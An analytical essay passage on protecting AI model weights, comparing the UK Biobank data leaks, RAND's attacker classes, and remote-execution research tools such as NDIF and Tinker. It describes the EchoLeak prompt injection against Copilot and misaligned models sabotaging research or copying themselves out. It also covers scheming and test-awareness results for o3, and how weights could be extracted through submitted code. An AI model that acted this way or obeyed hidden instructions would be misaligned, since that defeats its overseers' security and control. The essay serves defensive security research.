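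The data offered for sale in April 2026 came from somewhere else, namely the controlled platform that Biobank had introduced as a replacement for downloads. An anonymous researcher, apparently in China, alerted Biobank to a listing on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Staff then examined more than 160 listings there. Most offered consultancy or statistics that anyone could download, but three seemed to offer participants' records, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000 people. Biobank believes that nobody bought any. The investigation that UK Biobank (2026) published in June allows a comparison with the earlier accidents:

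| Exposure | Where the data had been | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to GitHub | Researchers' own systems, after a permitted download | Approved researchers, by accident |
| First listing | Controlled platform | A postgraduate using a registered colleague's account |
| Second listing | Controlled platform, Biobank believes | Unknown; the traces lead to two different projects |
| Third listing | Controlled platform | A temporary employee using a registered researcher's account |

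The platform blocked downloads of Biobank's original files but let users export their results, which they needed for publication. No person or program checked whether those results contained individual records. Biobank believes the people responsible altered the data before exporting it. Biobank's rules and training forbade this, but the platform did not prevent it. Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, yet under "safe outputs" it lists only a review of researchers' publications, which happens long after someone could have exported a file.

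An output checker would probably have noticed a table with a row for every participant. Biobank was already planning an automated check, partly because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. On 23 April it closed the platform and said it would not reopen it without a check in place.

Moving researchers onto a platform should prevent most accidental uploads to GitHub, because researchers who never hold the data cannot upload them. But many older copies remain. About 700 of the roughly 1,500 institutions that Biobank had allowed to download data had failed to confirm that they deleted their copies. The platform also did little to stop people who wanted to sell records. In at least two of the three cases, the person was not registered on the project, so Biobank had vetted and trained someone else. Biobank's account of these cases depends largely on what the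 hospitals told it, which it could not independently verify.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Data agencies usually start from what their users are likely to do. RAND starts from the resources that an attacker could bring, and sorts operations into five classes of what it calls operational capacity. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, use the same classes:

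| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups |
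| OC5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

An insider usually has far less money and skill than a criminal group but may already have access to what both want. RAND puts the two in the same class, OC3, because protecting against either takes a similar investment. The people behind the Xianyu listings would have belonged in OC3 if they had worked at an AI laboratory, although they seem to have needed little more than a colleague's account.

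*SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker in the highest class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. An OC5 team of 1,000 working for three years would put in 600 times as much labour as an OC3 team of ten working for six months. It could also intercept communications, break into buildings or get its own candidates hired.

A model that cost less than $200 million to train could still attract a $1 billion attack by a state. The SL5 draft mainly concerns laboratories close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth far more than their training cost because they could help to build their successors. RAND adds that states reuse existing tools and infrastructure, so one more theft costs them much less than the full price of developing the capability. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to only a few models. A laboratory that planned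 for a billion-dollar attack on every old checkpoint would burden its researchers for little benefit.

Health data holders cannot ignore state attackers either, although nobody is likely to spend $1 billion to learn one patient's diagnosis. UK Biobank's committee recommended an outside security review because state-backed hackers, among others, had threatened other healthcare organisations.

### Theft and leaks by people with access

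In 2025 the US Department of Justice charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Hurel and colleagues, prosecutors alleged that the employee took information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains AI models. Documents containing such information are tiny compared with a model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data that protected the weights could easily let the documents through.

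Hurel and colleagues also describe how the complete weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, in 2023 after Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers. Like UK Biobank when it still sent data to approved researchers, Meta could choose who received a copy but could not control what recipients did with it.

An intruder sometimes needs only an insider's credentials. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens, which work like passwords, from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to take large amounts of data. A system that relies on a user's good record gives no protection once someone else can log in as that user.

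Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who consistently gave the highest priority to threats involving people. These include bribery, extortion, seduction, and employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or conference talks. Former employees are a particular problem because they still have their knowledge after the company closes their accounts.

### AI agents that run research jobs

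AI laboratories increasingly let agents write and run experiments, and these agents may need the same access as human researchers. The SL5 draft treats a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the laboratory. According to the draft, defences against states should also help with this threat, but measures specific to misaligned models are left to later versions.

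As evidence for this concern, Hurel and colleagues cite tests reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Alexander Meinke and colleagues. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend.

An agent can also leak data without pursuing any goal of its own. In 2025 security researchers found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could hide instructions in an ordinary email, and Copilot would follow them when it processed the email and send private data to the attacker's server. A research agent that reads papers and code from the internet could encounter similar instructions. Even without an attacker, a coding assistant with broad access might show an employee material from a project she is not cleared to see.

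Agents could also produce far more work than people can review. If 1,000 agents each submitted one job an hour, they would submit 24,000 jobs a day. The ONS laboratory spent three minutes on each release request, and at that rate checking a day's jobs would take 1,200 hours, or a full day's work for 150 people. The laboratory would have to automate most of the checking.

A check that relies on approval by AI models may be less independent than it looks. Two copies of the same model could share a flaw or obey the same hidden instruction, so approval by both would be much weaker than approval by two people. The SL5 draft requires two authorisations for operations on weights, and at its highest sensitivity level at least one must come from a member of staff.

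### The usual safeguards against a stronger attacker

**Vetting** can exclude people with an obvious conflict of interest, but an intelligence agency can choose a candidate with a clean record or pressure an employee after she has passed. The SL5 draft therefore requires rescreening every 13 to 18 months, along with interviews for the most sensitive posts. Staff in those posts must also report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. The draft still calls private vetting inherently limited, because a company can use only sources lawfully open to it, and suggests that laboratories may need government help.

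Sanctions work best on people who expect a long career in the same field. After the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank banned the individuals and institutions it held responsible. A ban is a serious penalty for a hospital that wants to publish research, but it would do little to deter a foreign spy. A researcher facing blackmail might fear the blackmailer more than the loss of her job. AI agents have no careers to lose, so a laboratory has to restrict what they can do instead of relying on sanctions.

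Output checkers are trained to catch honest mistakes, and a stronger attacker would hide data where they do not look. The attacker could also try to bribe the checkers, who are attractive targets because a few people approve every release. Requiring two approvals helps, and the SL5 draft repeats the US government's advice to consider rotating the approvers, which makes collusion harder. Neither measure helps if the data is hidden in a file that looks harmless to both checkers.

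OpenSAFELY runs its jobs in **containers**. Containers on the same machine usually share the core of its operating system, and a flaw there can let a program escape its container. RAND advises laboratories aiming for SL3 to assume that an attacker may know of flaws nobody else has found. The SL5 draft goes further by requiring AI chips to protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over the computer that controls the chips.

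OpenSAFELY uses public logging to deter misuse, but this has little effect on someone acting under another person's name. Logs are more useful for reconstructing what happened, although this can be slow. After the listings appeared, UK Biobank had to get archived logs from its platform supplier, and it warned that the logs might be incomplete. Its independent risk expert noted that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip-off. A laboratory that discovered a theft of weights this late could identify the account involved but not recover the weights.

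### Why a laboratory cannot simply publish its code

OpenSAFELY's published programs contain no patient data, so they reveal nothing that the platform needs to protect. But a program for studying a new checkpoint might reveal the number of layers, an unusual architecture or a training method that competitors do not have.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such methods and design knowledge algorithmic insights. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. By that measure, a secret that halves the computing power needed for training is worth about eight months of the whole field's progress. A thief can run a stolen model straight away. Using a stolen training method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model.

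These secrets range from very short ideas to tens of thousands of lines of code, and none of them is safe in a public repository. Participants in the RAND workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, was short enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

A private log avoids publication but conflicts with compartmentalisation inside the laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this practice, giving each employee only the information she needs, the central principle for protecting insights. A reviewer who reads every program would learn the methods of every project and become an obvious target. Giving each project its own reviewers would limit what any one of them could reveal, but nobody would then see how outputs from different projects fit together. For weights, a shared cap on outgoing data can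 partly solve this problem because a machine can count bytes without anyone reading the code, but ideas are much harder to count.

The laboratory could keep some of the benefits of OpenSAFELY's log by publishing a hash of each program when it runs, then letting a trusted auditor confirm later that nobody had changed the code. This would give outsiders a dated record without revealing any methods. The laboratory could also publish programs that use only well-known techniques, if they do not describe a secret architecture. Both options would deter misuse less than full publication, since most outsiders would have nothing to read.

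### The case for stopping ordinary threats

A safeguard that cannot stop a billion-dollar operation may still be well worth having. RAND's classes are cumulative, so a state in OC5 can do everything a hobbyist can, and it has no reason to use a rare software flaw if it can find a password online. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's failures, which good routine security can reduce.

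The recorded cases support this. If researchers had worked on LLaMA through remote execution, with checks on what left the system, none of them would have had a file to post on BitTorrent. The same arrangement would have prevented the GitHub accidents and probably the exports from UK Biobank's platform. But national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states never became public, so simple attacks almost certainly make up a smaller share of all attacks than of the recorded ones.

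Remote execution also reduces the number of people and institutions that hold a copy. Suppose that each holder has a probability p of suffering a theft in a given year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of theft is 1% per holder, at least one theft is practically certain with 1,500 holders, about the number of institutions that UK Biobank allowed to download data. The chance of at least one theft is 63% with 100 holders and 18% with 20, the number of people RAND would allow to copy weights.

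Attackers would respond by concentrating on those 20 people. If that raised the risk for each of them to 5% a year, the overall chance would be 64%, and the laboratory would be no safer than with 100 holders at the original risk. To benefit from having fewer holders, the laboratory has to protect each of them much better. It could afford to do that for 20 people, but no company could vet, monitor and guard the staff of 1,500 institutions to the same standard.

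## Which research on checkpoints can be done by submitting code

Whether an output limit of 20 megabytes per researcher would be enough to study a checkpoint depends on the size of the result that has to be returned. A program can process terabytes of activations inside an enclave and return a single percentage, but other studies need far larger outputs.

### Sorting the work by its results

Suppose a researcher suspects that a checkpoint behaves better when it recognises a test. She has 1,000 test scenarios of 500 tokens each, and the model writes another 500 tokens in reply to each one. The model takes up 1 terabyte, with two bytes per weight, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. For the replies alone, the activations of one layer would take up

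1,000 × 500 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 10 gigabytes

Similar sums give the other sizes in this table, except that the adapters are the ones from the earlier example.

| What she might ask for | Size | Does it suit submitted jobs with checked results? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | A few bytes | Yes |
| Sampled text | 2 megabytes | Yes, in moderate amounts |
| Steering results | A few bytes as scores, 2 megabytes as text | Yes |
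| Trained probe | 20 kilobytes | Yes, if the probe stays inside and she takes out its accuracy |
| Logits | 100 gigabytes | Only if her program summarises them inside |
| Activations of one layer | 10 gigabytes | Only if her program summarises them inside |
| Gradients | 10 gigabytes for the inputs, 1 terabyte for the weights | Only if her program summarises them inside |
| Fine-tuned weights | 64 megabytes as adapters, 1 terabyte in full | Only if they stay inside and she tests them there |
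| Debugging a failing training run | Impossible to predict | Mostly not |

Text is less economical than it looks, since ten batches of replies would use up her whole budget.

Logits, activations and gradients are far too large to export, but researchers rarely need the raw values. A researcher might record activations to train a probe, or gradients to find out which words in a scenario influenced the reply most, and her program can do both inside the secure environment. Submitting code is harder early in a project, when she doesn't yet know what to calculate. She may want to plot the activations in ten different ways and follow up whichever plot looks odd. Each plot is a small file, but exploring this way would be very slow if she had to wait a day for a checker to review each one.

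Debugging a training run is also hard to do by submitting code, and delays are more expensive. If the loss suddenly jumps, the cause could be a bad batch of text, a faulty chip or a mistake in the code, and an engineer often can't tell what to examine next until she has seen the last measurement. Each idle day in a 100-day, $200 million run costs $2 million. The engineer could submit part of the work as a job, for example by restarting from the last good checkpoint with extra measurements switched on. For the rest, a laboratory would probably need a few vetted engineers working interactively inside the boundary, much like researchers in a census data centre.

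Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that most research at AI laboratories plausibly does not need direct access to the weights of the most capable models. Research on pretraining mostly uses small models, and engineers who make models run faster can usually work with early checkpoints that are not very capable. The post names interpretability as the main exception. These are one informed person's guesses, and the exception seems too broad, because interpretability researchers already run experiments on large models whose weights they do not hold.

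### Turning "truth" into "lie" on a remote model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs large open models for researchers, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write their experiments with nnsight, a free Python library. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The experiment changes three neurons, which are single numbers among the model's activations, and this reverses the meaning of the output, so that the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". The main lines are:

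```
lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The second line selects one step in the seventeenth of the model's 32 layers (Python counts from zero). As Python reads the indented lines, nnsight records them without running them. The result is an intervention graph, which lists each operation and the point where it connects to the model. At the end of the block, nnsight sends the graph to NDIF as a structured text file. NDIF's server, which already has the model in memory, runs it as far as the chosen step, sets the three neurons to 10 for the last token of the prompt, and runs the rest of the model. It then returns only the values marked with "save". If the researcher leaves out "remote=True", the same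 code runs on her own machine.

The example returns more data than it needs to. It saves about 128,000 logits for every token in the prompt, more than a megabyte in total, and the researcher's computer then picks the token with the highest score. If she moved that step into the indented block, only a few bytes would come back. A laboratory with a strict output budget would have to teach its researchers to do this, but it takes very little effort.

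Doing the analysis on the server is also faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers and sends activations back to the researcher whenever she wants to change them. The two took about the same time to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching, a standard technique in which researchers replace some activations with those from another prompt to see whether the answer changes. NDIF's server could make the replacement and calculate the effect without sending the activations anywhere.

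In another test, the researchers ran activation patching on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. For models with at least 3 billion weights, NDIF was faster than a high-performance computer reserved for them. Communication added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size. NDIF also saves the time needed to load a model, which grows with the model's size.

Such a service would be useful because many researchers lack the hardware or engineering skill to run the more capable open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on a general-knowledge test where guessing would score 25%, even though better open models were available. NDIF now hosts models as large as Llama-3.1-405B and can load others on request, including checkpoints, according to its *Unlock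 the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

All of this shows that researchers can do detailed interpretability work by submitting code, but not that a laboratory could keep the weights secret from them, because anyone with enough storage can download the models NDIF hosts.

### How NDIF restricts submitted code

NDIF's restrictions mainly protect researchers from one another. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the server receives a graph of tensor operations (calculations on tables of numbers) instead of an arbitrary program. The server applies each researcher's changes only to her own run, so many people can share one model. She works with a copy of the model's parameters and cannot alter the originals. She can use only models whose providers have authorised her.

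A secret checkpoint would need more protection. A researcher who can calculate with a copy of the weights can apparently save that copy. If the laboratory removed the copy, she could still save enough inputs and outputs of one layer to solve for its weights. Stealing weights would take only a few of the 217 basic tensor operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and nnsight supports all of them.

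The laboratory would also have to hide the model's architecture, if it considers that secret. Before submitting a job to NDIF, a researcher downloads an outline of the model that shows every layer and its dimensions but contains no weights. The outline makes it easier to write correct code, but it reveals facts such as the model's width, which Carlini and colleagues had to work out from logits.

The graph gives a laboratory a list of every operation, which LISSY never had, so software can trace each saved value back to the activations it came from. The dimensions of a result are also usually known in advance, so the server could calculate how many bytes a job will return before running it and refuse any job that exceeds the researcher's budget. LISSY can measure a listing only after the program has produced it.

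*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes the same approach for closed models, with limits on outgoing data. Bau argues that researchers could do the full range of legitimate work with very small downloads, so the provider could set low limits. That seems right for planned experiments but too optimistic for work such as debugging a training run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also consider it technically feasible for companies to offer nnsight access to their own models, though they acknowledge that NDIF itself gives no access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

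A narrower interface would be easier to secure. With *vLLM-Lens*, the recording tool from Pour Demain's enclave test, a researcher can request activations or apply a steering vector by adding an option to an ordinary query. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the tool adds to the activations, for example to make the model act as if nobody were testing it. A laboratory could approve these two options once and limit how much each returns. This approach would have the same drawbacks as DataAnalyser's fixed menus.

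By 2021, Anthropic had an internal tool for remote experiments called Garcon. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it as a proprietary system for inspecting and modifying large models on a remote cluster. Users could attach any code to a model, so it was unsafe for them to share a running model, and giving each user a separate one was expensive. Unrestricted code could presumably have written the weights to a file. Garcon is early evidence that a laboratory's own interpretability researchers could work remotely, but its design would not have kept the weights from them.

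### Fine-tuning through a remote interface

Fine-tuning might seem to require the weights, since it changes them. Tinker, a commercial service from the company Thinking Machines, separates the two. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a researcher writes the training loop on an ordinary computer and calls a few functions that run on the company's servers:

1. "forward_backward" runs the model on her examples and calculates the gradients of the loss function she has chosen.
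2. "optim_step" uses the gradients to update an adapter.
3. "sample" generates text from the adapted model, so that she can see what it has learned.

The gradients stay on the server. Researchers can use these functions to build most of the common training methods. Thinking Machines reports that a Princeton group trained models to prove theorems this way, and that Redwood Research trained a model with 32 billion weights on difficult AI control tasks. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

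A Redwood Research post argues that an interface like Tinker's could improve security at AI companies. Its author guesses that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading companies run scripts on machines that can read the weights. The interface would give them nearly the same freedom without that access. The post discloses that Redwood had early access to Tinker. The author also warns that a researcher could use the interface to train a model to misbehave without the monitors noticing, and that nobody yet knows whether this can be prevented.

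Tinker differs from remote execution in that a researcher sends hundreds or thousands of separate calls, and the result of one can determine the next. People could not check each result in time, so a laboratory would do better to run the whole training loop inside the boundary as a single job. Thinking Machines also lets users download the weights they have trained. That is reasonable for adapters to open models, but a laboratory would have to remove the feature.

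### What can stand in for a secret checkpoint

OpenSAFELY's researchers test their programs on invented patient records. The simplest equivalent for a checkpoint keeps only the dimensions and data type of each tensor, without its values. nnsight can use a PyTorch feature to do this while it builds a graph. This check can find, without running either model, that a steering vector made for Llama-3.1-8B does not fit the activations of Llama-3.1-405B, because the vector has 4,096 numbers and the activations have 16,384.

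A model with random weights allows a fuller test of the code, because the program runs and produces output of the right size. The test is about as informative as running code on OpenSAFELY's dummy patients. It can reveal a crash or a missing file, but the output is gibberish, so it can't show whether a probe has found anything meaningful.

A small open model is a much better stand-in for most purposes. NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends that researchers develop a method on a small model on their own computers and then run the same code on a large one. However, the details found on the small model do not carry over to the large one. Neuron 394 in one model is unrelated to neuron 394 in another, and a steering strength that works well in a small model may do nothing in a large one or turn its replies into nonsense. The program therefore has to search for the right layer and strength again on the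 real checkpoint.

The bigger problem is behaviour that the small model lacks. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and found that some had given up projects on behaviour that only the most capable systems show, because they could not get access to one. In the opening example, if the small model never recognises a test, the researcher's probe will do no better than chance. Mislabelled scenarios would produce the same result, so she cannot learn from the trial whether the program works.

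She could create the missing behaviour on purpose by fine-tuning the small model to refuse dangerous requests only when the prompt mentions an exam, then check that her probe detects the difference. This is like giving OpenSAFELY a dummy table with deliberate mistakes. The check would expose a wrong label or a broken probe, but the real checkpoint might have a completely different internal representation of being tested.

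AI laboratories can make better stand-ins for their models than health services can for patient records. An early checkpoint from the same training run has exactly the same dimensions as the final one but few of its abilities, so losing it would matter less. Patient records have no such early version. The early checkpoint still reveals the architecture, so it should probably stay inside the laboratory. It also may not show the behaviour being studied.

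Both kinds of research therefore need a way to examine unexpected results on the real records or model. An epidemiologist can ask for another table when a rate looks strange, but a researcher with a strange probe result will often want to read the model's replies that produced it. These replies usually contain no one's private information, so a laboratory can show them to her on a screen more readily than a hospital could show her patients' medical histories.

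### What evaluators ask for

Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model prompts and read its replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this access. Black-box testing works the same way whatever is inside the model, exposes less than deeper access, and tests the system's actual behaviour. Bucknall and Trager found that many evaluations needed only sampled text, preferably after fine-tuning, while interpretability research typically required both reading and changing a model's internals.

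Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take the opposite view of how far such access can go. Charnock and colleagues, who draw on that work, report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. They propose three levels of access:

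- **AL1** consists of prompts and replies.
- **AL2** adds limited access to internals, such as logits and some activations, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with any loss function.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers keep the weights on their own servers and give evaluators access through an interface or on site, so even at AL3, evaluators do not need their own copy.

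The case for deeper access has become stronger since 2024 because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed passages of o3's reasoning about whether it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in other cases, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model's behaviour in a black-box test may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

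Reading the reasoning does not solve the problem completely. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time. Methods that examined its activations found unstated awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have at least the following:

- The model's complete reasoning, without summaries or edits.
- Fine-tuning.
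- Versions of the model with weaker safeguards.
- Activations.
- Any steering tools the company uses to make a test seem real to the model.

Submitted jobs could meet most of these requests. An evaluator could send in a program that edits the reasoning, steers the model or trains a probe, and take out only the resulting rates. The experiment on o3 produced four percentages, and the comparison for Mythos Preview produced two. Complete reasoning is harder to release because a competitor could use it to train an imitation of the model. If each of 1,000 scenarios produced 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the text would take up about 20 megabytes. Evaluators would probably have to read it inside the boundary. Apollo Research expects that the most sensitive work could take place in isolated environments.

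Giving evaluators enough time would be harder. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days. If checking results took a week, as it can at OpenSAFELY, evaluators would get one round of results in a week and four in 20 business days. Neither would be enough to follow up a surprising result properly. Software would have to release scores and other short results immediately, leaving people to check only unusual requests.

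Evaluators need some information that they cannot get by running code. Charnock and colleagues also want them to know what was in the training data, which safeguards were switched on and what the company's own tests found. Apollo Research asks that outsiders get access equivalent to that of internal teams unless the company can show that they do not need it. A system for submitting code would make equivalent access easier to provide, but a company could also offer a very narrow system and call it sufficient. The European code requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice, and RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that the field still has no shared working definition of access.
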